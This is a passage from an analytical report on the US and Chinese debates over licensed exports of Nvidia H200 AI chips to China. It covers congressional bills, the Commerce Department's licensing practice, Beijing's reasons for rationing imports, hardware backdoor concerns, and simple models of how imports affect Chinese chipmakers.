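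Beijing has since admitted tens of thousands of H200s and let Chinese companies keep far more in Hong Kong, so Sacks's description of outright rejection now looks too simple. Partial admission is arguably worse for his original argument than rejection, because China chooses how many chips enter and for what purpose.

### The case for refusal

Opponents of the sales point out that China has plenty of engineers and electricity, but its factories cannot make enough good AI chips. Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress, two American think tanks, consider computing power the main limit on Chinese AI. On this view, an imported chip adds to what Chinese companies can train and run, even if they also buy everything Huawei can produce. This contradicts the assumption that an H200 replaces a Huawei chip, because Nvidia cannot take sales from Huawei when Huawei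 has already sold all its output.

Mast said at a hearing on 14 January 2026 that if Nvidia could sell freely to China, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". In April he and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, received a classified briefing from the CIA, the National Security Agency and two departments. In a statement afterwards, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), they said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened the American advantage. The public cannot check the evidence behind that judgement, and both chairmen already supported the controls.

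EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips, so it has a commercial interest in blocking these sales, much as Nvidia has one in making them.

The next premise is that a civilian buyer can serve the military. The licensing rule prohibits military use, but China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove barriers between commercial technology and the armed forces. Representative Jim Costa, a Democrat, said this made the prohibition unconvincing. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the January hearing that the requirement "would be very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". He expected the H200 to help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare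 and autonomous drones, among other things.

Since November, opponents of the sales have been able to cite four approved buyers that are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. This example is weaker than it sounds because the list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List and does not by itself prohibit exports. Inquisitr also notes that some of the approved recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The overlap shows that two parts of the government assessed the same companies differently, but it gives little evidence of what Tencent or BYD would do with an H200.

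Opponents also deny that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. They argue that Beijing decided long ago to replace American suppliers and will do so whatever Washington sells in the meantime. In their view, American chips would help Chinese companies while domestic ones are scarce, and the American suppliers would then lose the market. Sacks's remark supports this argument, since he too concluded that China preferred its own semiconductors.

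Finally, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. Mast wants American and allied companies to get the best technology first, without competing with Chinese buyers for it, according to MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Panel Plans to Soon Codify Trump AI Action Plan*. Moolenaar expresses the same concern in his warning about the memory shortage.

In The Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race* (2026), Mast said that Congress had no business telling chip companies where to sell, but he made an exception for these chips because they matter to military power. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, puts more of the blame on Nvidia and the officials who license it. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that at the hearing on 3 December she accused Huang of raising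 profits "by putting America's national security at risk" and asked why the government had let him.

### Selling within strict limits

Some opponents of selling the H200 to China would accept sales of weaker chips. In August 2025, while the administration was licensing the H20, Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold". It would let American companies sell China chips only slightly better than those Chinese factories already made in volume, and would keep China's total computing power at about a tenth of the American total.

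The second part of his proposal sets a ceiling on imports. If *A* is American computing power and *D* is what China gets from its own chips, imports *M* must satisfy:

*M* ≤ 0.1 × *A* − *D*

Suppose, with invented figures, that American companies have the equivalent of 20 million H200s and China has made the equivalent of 1 million. China could import another 1 million. If the total China had made grew to 1.5 million while the American figure stayed the same, the allowance would fall to 500,000. BIS's cap, by contrast, does not depend on Chinese production.

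A supporter of licensed sales would object that the allowance shrinks as Huawei grows, so Nvidia would lose access to the Chinese market just when competing there mattered most. The government would also need a reliable estimate of Chinese production, and officials could disagree about which chips count as slightly better than Huawei's. An H200, for example, has about 24 per cent more computing power than an Ascend 910C and 50 per cent more memory speed.

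Other Republicans would judge the policy by its enforcement. Representative Bill Huizenga welcomed BIS's rule in January but warned that rules are "only as good as your willingness to enforce them". Even Mast, who advised Trump against selling the H200, defended the rule's conditions several times when Democrats attacked them at the hearing.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's announcement. The acronym's full title refers to "Oversight of Verified Exports" and to restrictions on "weaponizable" technology, according to Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*. He modelled the bill on the arms sales law, which requires the government to tell Congress about a large sale before it goes ahead.

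The version his committee approved has two thresholds. Chips above the lower one need a licence for export to China and other countries of concern. The original draft set the level for congressional oversight at the H20's capabilities, Bloomberg reported in *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Chips above the upper threshold face a ban. In January, the ban was to last at least two years and cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The H200 falls between the two thresholds, so BIS could still license it, but Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution.

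Congress would struggle to use that power. A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and a president whose own officials had approved the licence would probably veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed all of them.

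Notice to Congress might matter more. Under Mast's bill, Congress would have learned of the licences before the chips left. Instead, members struggled for months to learn what BIS had licensed. Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, demanded the records under the Export Control Reform Act, which entitles certain committee leaders to them (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under*). In May 2026 Senator Chris Coons was still asking Lutnick how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had shipped (Bloomberg, *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick*, 2026).

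The bill would also write the security provisions of BIS's January rule into law, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). BIS could then no longer drop them by issuing another rule.

The committee approved the bill on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, both Republicans, voted against it and did not explain why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, who voted present, said the bill would start to make Congress a regulator, and "Congress is not a good regulator". He suggested moving the congressional review to the start of the application process, so that it would not hold up production.

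The margin can be a misleading guide to opinion on the H200. Democrats offered an amendment stating that selling the chip to China endangers national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines. Many Republicans were evidently willing to oversee the president's policy but not to condemn it. Meeks said he wished the bill banned the H200 directly, but he voted for it because it would delay sales and allow review.

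### Related bills and the defence bill

The table shows the main proposals and how far each had got by 9 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months | In the House's final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Strengthen safeguards against diversion of exported chips | In the House's final defence bill |
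| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including by foreign companies | In the House's final defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies serve American buyers before foreign ones | Removed from the previous year's defence bill |
| SAFE Chips Act | Block chips better than the H20 class for 30 months | Not among the three chip bills in the package |
| Meeks's bill of December 2025 | Ban the most advanced chips, including the H200 | Not among the three chip bills in the package |

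The Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the United States. Its sponsors originally wanted exporters to build location verification into each chip. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Mast connected the bill to the war in Iran and to decisions about nuclear weapons, arguing that the United States needs confidence that exported chips stay out of Chinese military hands. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced just before Trump's announcement, would have blocked the H200 sales outright. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* groups it with Mast's bill.

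Supporters of these measures have tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets Pentagon policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure in it is much more likely to become law than one on its own. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the bill. BIS then put a milder version into its January rule, which required exporters to certify that Chinese sales would not delay American orders.

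The second attempt went better. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It was one of three measures aimed at China, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Opponents in Washington asked for a defence bill without such additions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wrote in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that such a bill would protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

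The sponsors needed one last approval, from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Politico reported that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the bills, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

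That morning Scott also chaired the hearing where Huang testified. Nvidia had by then rehired Huang as chief executive. Senators questioned him about smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang had told House members two days earlier that he never gave her confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia products to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

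By 9 December the three bills were in the House's final text, and Congress was on course to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The hearing increased support for them, although it mostly concerned chips that had allegedly reached China without a licence.

The package would do little to settle the argument over the H200. Its ban covers Blackwell-class chips, which BIS already refuses to license for China, and Faisal describes the H200 as still open to case-by-case approval. The ban's main effect would be to stop Trump or a successor from offering Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation while the ban lasted. It is less clear how much of the congressional review in Mast's January version survived the negotiations. If it did survive, future H200 licences would face delay and publicity, but the president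 could still have them approved.

### How BIS handled the applications

Critics accuse BIS of approving H200s too quickly and nearly everything else too slowly. The first charge comes from The Information's November 2026 report that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Two of its three sources said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

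An objection from another department does not automatically stop a licence. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department considers the case, and the chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a higher committee, which votes, and eventually to the president. Kessler could therefore have lawfully overruled other departments if he let them appeal. Nothing published so far establishes whether he did, and the sources are anonymous.

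A separate report raised doubts about the vetting of buyers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted firm. The licensing rule depends on knowing who the parties to a sale are, so a case like this makes it harder to defend the sales by pointing to their safeguards, though an empty office does not prove that anyone diverted chips.

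Current and former officials were already complaining about delays in September 2025, when they told The Wire China, for *Walling Off China* (2025), that trade negotiations had taken priority over export controls and that tens of thousands of applications were stuck. The following spring, more than 20 people described similar problems to Bloomberg, whose report Transport Topics carried as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. According to the report, Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors had rarely intervened in individual cases. When companies complained about the wait, he told them to call him. BIS had also lost 19 per cent of its staff since 2024.

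The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a person familiar with the bureau's work disputed much of this. BIS processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025 than the year before, which the person attributed partly to a 15 per cent drop in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together, these two factors could account for the whole decline, since 43 days are about 12 per cent of a year and 0.85 × 0.88 is about 0.75. This assumes that BIS processed nothing during the shutdown and that the shutdown did not itself cause some of the drop in applications.

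The shutdown also does not explain why licences took so long. Chip companies were already waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, before it began, compared with 38 days across all BIS applications in the 2023 fiscal year. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from an industry association and covers only its members. But licensing officers had also received instructions early in 2025 to suspend processing.

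Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, defended the closer supervision. He called BIS's approach "nimble and hands-on" and said the government would no longer rubber-stamp decisions with serious security implications. Kessler told Congress in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. By then, the agency had not added a company to its export blacklist since October.

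The charges of haste and delay can both be true. If a few senior officials personally control licensing, applications they care about can move quickly while routine ones wait, and Trump had publicly promised that H200 sales would go ahead. Desai's defence is harder to reconcile with The Information's account, because closer supervision should make approvals more careful, but overruling the departments that raise security concerns would remove one of the main checks.

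### The factual questions behind the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much commercial gain could justify a given military risk, but most of it is about four questions of fact.

| Question | Supporters of licensed sales | Supporters of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Do H200 imports slow China's own chipmaking? | Yes, by taking customers and revenue from Huawei | No, because Beijing will protect and fund its chipmakers anyway |
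| How much would they add to China's computing power? | Too little to threaten the American lead | A great deal, because Chinese factories make so few good chips |
| Can BIS keep licensed chips from military users? | Yes, with vetting and conditions on use | No, because civilian companies can serve the military |
| Does selling give Washington influence over Beijing? | Yes, as long as Chinese developers depend on American chips and software | No, because China buys only what it needs while it builds replacements |

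## The Chinese case for rationing, and the buyers' case for more chips

Chinese officials often advocate self-reliance in AI, but they have said very little in public about why they limit imports of the H200. On 29 January 2026, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm press reports of the first approvals. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities (白, *中国已批准进口首批英伟达H200人工智能芯片?*). In July, another journalist asked the Commerce Ministry whether some H200s had reached China and whether the country planned to buy more. The ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said he was not familiar with the matter (雪花, 2026, *美国称英伟达H200芯片卖给了中国*).

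Most accounts of Beijing's reasons therefore rely on general speeches, the national plan, state media and Chinese scholars, or on what foreign analysts infer from them.

### What officials have said, and what others infer

The most senior official to speak on the subject is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's top leadership. He told a conference in Fuzhou on 29 April 2026 that Chinese AI had to innovate independently "to have the confidence to withstand any containment or suppression", as translated in Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026). Trivium inferred that the speech helped explain why no H200s were arriving. The official summary, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), does not mention Nvidia. According to Xinhua, Ding also called for more international collaboration on computing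 power.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign technology and for "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, as quoted in Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The plan also calls for more high-performance computing for AI and for a study of whether to build very large AI clusters, according to the Chinese text printed by Hubei Daily (2026). These aims conflict in the short run because a company that needs a large cluster this year can build it sooner with imported chips.

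The table pairs each argument for rationing with the closest public statement by a Chinese official or official body. None of the statements is about the H200.

| Argument | Closest official statement | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Washington can cut off the supply | Ding, April 2026 | Chinese AI in general |
| Domestic chipmakers need orders | Five-year plan, March 2026 | Integrated circuits in general |
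| Foreign chips may contain hidden functions | Cyberspace Administration, July 2025 | The H20 |
| Limited imports can ease a shortage | Five-year plan, March 2026 | The supply of computing power in general |

### A supplier that another government can cut off

When Washington suddenly required licences for the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies that had built their systems around the chip lost their supply. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of the Chinese debate, Wang and Delach treat this as the main reason for caution about the H200. They cite a December 2025 commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, which argued that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged.

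Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made a similar point in January 2026. He said that Washington sometimes lifts its bans and sometimes applies pressure, so users cannot tell what it intends (倪 and 文, *美政府“放行”后,外媒议论英伟达H200在华销售前景*, 2026, in Chinese). He also wondered whether the H200 offer was meant to make China let down its guard, according to Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026). Wei has influence with policymakers but does not speak for the government.

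Another complaint was Nvidia's reported demand for full prepayment, which the state-run Global Times called "harsh and unequal", according to Financial News (2026). Nvidia denied making the demand. Such terms would make the buyer bear the loss each time either government changed its policy.

Events in November 2026 strengthened the argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Lutnick of being too lax about technology exports to China, and Trump rejected the criticism, according to Sputnik's *英伟达临时CEO：英伟达不再向中国供应H200人工智能芯片* (2026). A week later Nvidia stopped shipping H200 chips to China, so Chinese buyers now have to worry about Nvidia's decisions as well as Washington's. Nvidia announced the halt on the same day as a new committee to oversee its compliance with export controls, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026).

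A Chinese company that expects to be cut off from Nvidia might sensibly buy as many H200s as it can beforehand, since the chips will keep working after sales stop. An unreliable supplier is therefore not enough reason to buy less. Beijing's case for limits also depends on the claim that buying now makes it harder to leave Nvidia later.

That claim is about software. Engineers would have to rewrite much of their CUDA code for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Wang and Delach quote a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and urged China to develop its own programming tools.

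American officials have encouraged this suspicion. Lutnick said on CNBC that month that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after he and Bessent argued that H20 sales could curb Huawei's growth. China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for the H20. Supporters of the sales in Washington and opponents of the purchases in Beijing thus both predict that the chips would make Chinese developers dependent on American software, which only the supporters want.

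### Guaranteed orders for Chinese chipmakers

Designing an AI chip costs a great deal no matter how many the company sells, so large orders spread that cost over more chips. Customers also find faults that the designers missed, and programmers have more reason to write tools for a chip that many people use. Wang and Delach describe a fear in China that H200 sales would deprive domestic chipmakers of these benefits just when they need them most.

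State media have come close to saying this. Economic Daily pointed out that Chinese AI chips had entered official procurement lists, and People's Daily argued that acquiring foreign chips would not free China from American pressure without domestic advances in chip design, manufacturing and software. The claim that China is keeping the H200 out for this reason is mostly inference by others. Bloomberg, in the report carried by The Straits Times, attributed the slow approvals partly to a fear that a flood of American chips would hold back the domestic industry, but named no official who had said so. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*, Lutnick gave the same explanation in April 2026, though he had an interest in blaming Beijing for the lack of sales.

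Wei's view is more mixed. In September 2025 he urged China and other Asian countries to stop using Nvidia's chips for AI and develop more specialised ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs*. Four months later he told the Global Times that "appropriately introducing" advanced products could relieve short-term demand in fields such as scientific research and healthcare. He added that competition at this level forces Chinese companies to improve their designs, packaging and software tools quickly. Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026) presented the interview as support for imports, but Wei also warned that China must not waver in developing its own chips.

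If competition helps Chinese chipmakers, shutting out the H200 altogether would hurt them. Protection may also be unnecessary if demand is large enough. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei* thought the Chinese market had room for both American and domestic chips.

Supporters of domestic chips also point to China's plentiful electricity. 雪花 argues that Chinese data centres do not need the most advanced manufacturing because they can use less efficient processors and more power. Cheap power addresses the running costs of those processors, but it does not help a factory make more chips. The article is also unreliable on demand for the H200. It wrongly describes the chip as a cut-down export model, when the licensed H200 is the same one Nvidia sells in the United States.

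### The H20 summons and the fear of hidden functions

The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company learned that it could resume H20 sales. According to Geopolitechs' full translation of the notice, the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways around a device's normal security) in the H20 and submit supporting documents. It did not say it had found a backdoor. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

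Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law, and it did not begin a formal cybersecurity review like the one Micron failed in 2023. Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). That is a trivial sum for Nvidia, which could lose far more from the damage to customers' confidence.

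The next day, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" (Reuters, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that People's Daily had never printed the commentary, though many news organisations took it for an editorial in the newspaper. A member of the newspaper's commentary staff had posted it on the messaging app WeChat in a chatty style, with a video. The commentary therefore carried much less authority than an editorial approved by the leadership, and is better evidence of a publicity campaign than of a decision to exclude Nvidia.

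In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled AI chips, as DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* reported. 马 and 武 (2025) add in the Global Times article *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* that Representative Bill Foster, who supported the proposal, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks to make sure advanced chips were not in "countries of concern".

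A location check does not need access to the user's data. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds the distance *d* in kilometres must satisfy:

*d* ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t*

If a reply takes 12 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of the server. Foster's idea also requires a mechanism in the chip or its software that then stops the chip from running.

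Chinese security specialists quoted by 马 and 武 described several ways to do this. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that such code could be in the driver, the software a computer uses to control the chip, and that users could not fully inspect every update. Analysts at Qi An Xin, another security company, suggested that a program that runs at start-up could check the chip's location or authorisation, then slow the chip down or disable it. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argued that Nvidia's denial was hard to verify quickly because most of the design is secret.

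These arguments show that a shutdown function is possible, but not that the H20 or the H200 has one. Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to avoid hidden functions, since customers everywhere would distrust its chips if one were discovered. Nvidia and its Chinese critics both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency wanted in secure telephones in 1993 so that the government could obtain the contents of calls. Researchers later found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia uses the case to argue that built-in backdoors are a mistake, while 马 and 武 take it as proof that American agencies have tried this before.

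The security argument may soon get stronger. The Chip Security Act was in the House's final defence bill by 9 December 2026, and if the law requires location checks, Chinese officials can cite a legal requirement rather than a proposal. Licensed H200s also have to pass through an American laboratory before export, which gives suspicious buyers another reason for concern.

### The companies' case for more imports

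Chinese technology companies have argued for imports mostly in private. By January 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance had both told Nvidia they were interested in more than 200,000 H200s, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asia Times. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* says the large companies signal their need cautiously because the subject is politically sensitive. No executive at Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance or DeepSeek appears to have publicly criticised Beijing's limits.

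Some buyers have spoken openly about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American laboratories could devote enormous computing power to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Both statements support the case for more chips, but Liang was complaining about American controls and Lin was comparing resources, so neither was asking Beijing to change its policy.

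The commercial argument for more chips is that a shortage reduces sales as well as hindering research. Trivium estimated in April 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories earned about 1% as much as their American rivals, and said limited computing power was capping their growth. It called Beijing's refusal to let in H200s "a huge mistake" because the AI companies are the chipmakers' only customers. Low prices and the free release of many Chinese models also contribute to the revenue gap, so more chips alone would not close it.

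Software is another reason to prefer Nvidia. At a 2025 industry exhibition in Shenzhen, Jarod Wang, who works for a chip design company there, said that the most advanced AI software was geared to foreign chips (Michigan Public, 2025). An engineer who has to adapt that software to a Huawei chip has less time to work on the model than a competitor in California.

Having more chips can shorten a training run by months. By a rough calculation, a run of 10²⁶ operations on H200s achieving 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 290 days with the 10,000 chips that several companies had each obtained by November, and about 39 days with the 75,000 that an American licence apparently allowed each buyer. A model that arrives eight months late may be out of date, though the real delay would be shorter because companies can add chips they already own or rent abroad.

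The evidence that Chinese companies need more chips is mixed. In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough AI processors and no plans to buy H20s, and would rely on more efficient software and domestic chips, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). Three months later it blamed a lack of chips for lower spending. Tencent may have misjudged its needs, or may have played them down while Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases.

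Some buyers also make chips. Wang and Delach report that Alibaba introduced the Zhenwu 810E, a chip for training and inference, while it waited for H200s. TrendForce reported in July that Chinese AI developers were speeding up work on their own chips because of the shortage. Such a company wants imports for its AI business but may benefit from limits on its competitors' imports.

### Dividing the work and the buyers

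Officials have tried to satisfy both chipmakers and AI companies by steering H200s towards training and Chinese chips towards inference. They have not published their reasoning. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July approvals a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of chips for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, thought Beijing might allow imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

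Reliability and software are better reasons than hardware specifications to reserve the H200 for training. On specifications alone, the H200 would seem better used for inference, because its advantage over Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 24 per cent in computing power but 50 per cent in memory speed, which matters most for inference. The thousands of chips in a training run wait for one another, so a fault in one can interrupt them all. Inference consists of separate requests, and an operator can send a request to another server if one fails. Engineers also change training code constantly, whereas they can adapt a finished model to a Chinese chip and then run it there for months.

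DeepSeek's experience supports this. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the company failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, which delayed the model.

The division also limits the harm Washington could do by cutting off Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company might have to postpone its next model, but its existing services would keep running on Chinese hardware. Chinese chipmakers would also get the larger and steadier part of the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs 100,000 H200s for training and 300,000 for inference. Under the division, it imports the 100,000 for training and buys Chinese chips for inference. If memory speed limits inference speed, it needs 450,000 Ascend 910Cs to replace the other H200s.

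The company would then have to house and power 150,000 extra chips, if Huawei can supply them, and maintain software for two kinds of hardware. Customers pay for inference, so a shortage of Chinese chips would hurt revenue even if training went well. The division is also hard to follow or check because the boundary between training and inference is blurred.

Supporters of self-reliance can object that the division protects Chinese chipmakers in the wrong half of the market. Engineers who train new models decide which software the rest of the industry uses, so letting them stay with Nvidia preserves the dependence on CUDA that Beijing wants to end. Chinese chipmakers would also not learn of the faults and requests that come up only in large training runs.

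Officials also set different rules for different buyers. In December 2025 MLex's *China to weigh AI gains with self-reliance, security* (2025) predicted that Beijing would let commercial companies buy H200s while keeping state systems on domestic hardware, much as the later reports described. The earlier guidance on the H20 considered how the chips would be used as well as who owned the company. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the guidance was strongest against using them for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. These restrictions keep foreign chips away from the most sensitive data and reserve part of the market for Chinese chipmakers.

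The five-year plan makes that line harder to enforce, because it encourages government purchases of computing services and the rental of computing power. A ministry that cannot own an H200 might use one through a private cloud company. If officials prohibit this, the cloud company needs separate hardware for its state customers.

A remote shutdown at Alibaba or ByteDance would disrupt services that hundreds of millions of people use, even if the chips were kept in Hong Kong. Officials have accepted that risk on a limited scale by letting private companies import some H200s. They may consider a shutdown unlikely, or care more about protecting chipmakers than the security warnings suggest.

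### The claims Beijing's case depends on

Beijing's case depends on several factual claims, some better supported than others. The claim that American supply is unreliable is well supported, since Chinese buyers lost access to the H20 in 2025 and to new H200 shipments in 2026. No public evidence supports the claim that Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, though a future American law could require some form of tracking.

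The industrial argument for rationing holds only if Chinese chipmakers lack customers. If they already sell every chip they can make, keeping out an H200 gives them no extra sales and leaves an AI company one chip short. Rationing also has to move engineers onto Chinese software, which it will not do if they rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy weaker ones that still run CUDA. Finally, Chinese factories must supply enough chips for inference before the delay makes AI companies lose customers and researchers for good.

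## Whether American chips slow China's own chipmaking

American supporters of licensed sales expect Chinese companies that import H200s to order fewer chips from Huawei. Opponents answer that Chinese chipmakers already sell everything they can make, so imports only add to China's total supply. In arguing for rationing imports, Beijing agrees with the supporters' prediction and also predicts that, in the longer term, chipmakers with guaranteed customers will invest more and improve faster.

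The American disagreement is easier to test because it concerns current sales. The answer depends on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

### When an import displaces a Chinese chip

Let *K* be the number of chips that Chinese factories can make in a year, *D* the number that buyers would order from them if there were no imports, and *M* the number of imports. If each import replaces one Chinese order, then:

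sales of Chinese chips = min(*K*, *D* − *M*)

The table applies this to 200,000 imports, using invented figures.

| Situation | Factories can make | Orders without imports | Chinese chips sold without imports | Chinese chips sold with imports | All chips, with imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Too few customers | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
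| Small backlog | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,100,000 |

Imports reduce Chinese chipmakers' sales only when they exceed the backlog, *D* − *K*, which is the number of chips on order that Chinese factories cannot supply. If the backlog is 600,000, up to 600,000 imports shorten the queue without reducing Chinese sales. If it is 100,000, the first 100,000 imports have no effect on those sales, but each additional import displaces a Chinese chip. If buyers want only 800,000 chips, there is no backlog, so every import displaces a Chinese chip and the country ends up with no more chips than it would have had without imports.

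The number of Chinese chips an H200 replaces depends on what the buyer needs. It replaces none if the buyer needs it for work that no Chinese chip can do. If the buyer only needs a total amount of computing power, it replaces more than one, since an H200 has the computing power of 1.24 Ascend 910Cs.

Imports can also lower prices, which hurts a chipmaker even if it sells every chip it makes. If competition lowered the price of 1 million chips by 10,000 yuan each, Chinese chipmakers would have 10 billion yuan less to spend on their next designs. Opponents of the sales could therefore be right about how many chips Huawei would sell but overlook the revenue it would lose.

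### How many chips China makes

Huawei is the largest Chinese producer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. For 2026, Epoch worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chips could use it:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory than HBM
- 430,000 older 910Cs, with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained by smuggling
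- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the most advanced model, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 more 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Epoch describes its figure for smuggled memory as highly speculative, because it infers the quantity from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

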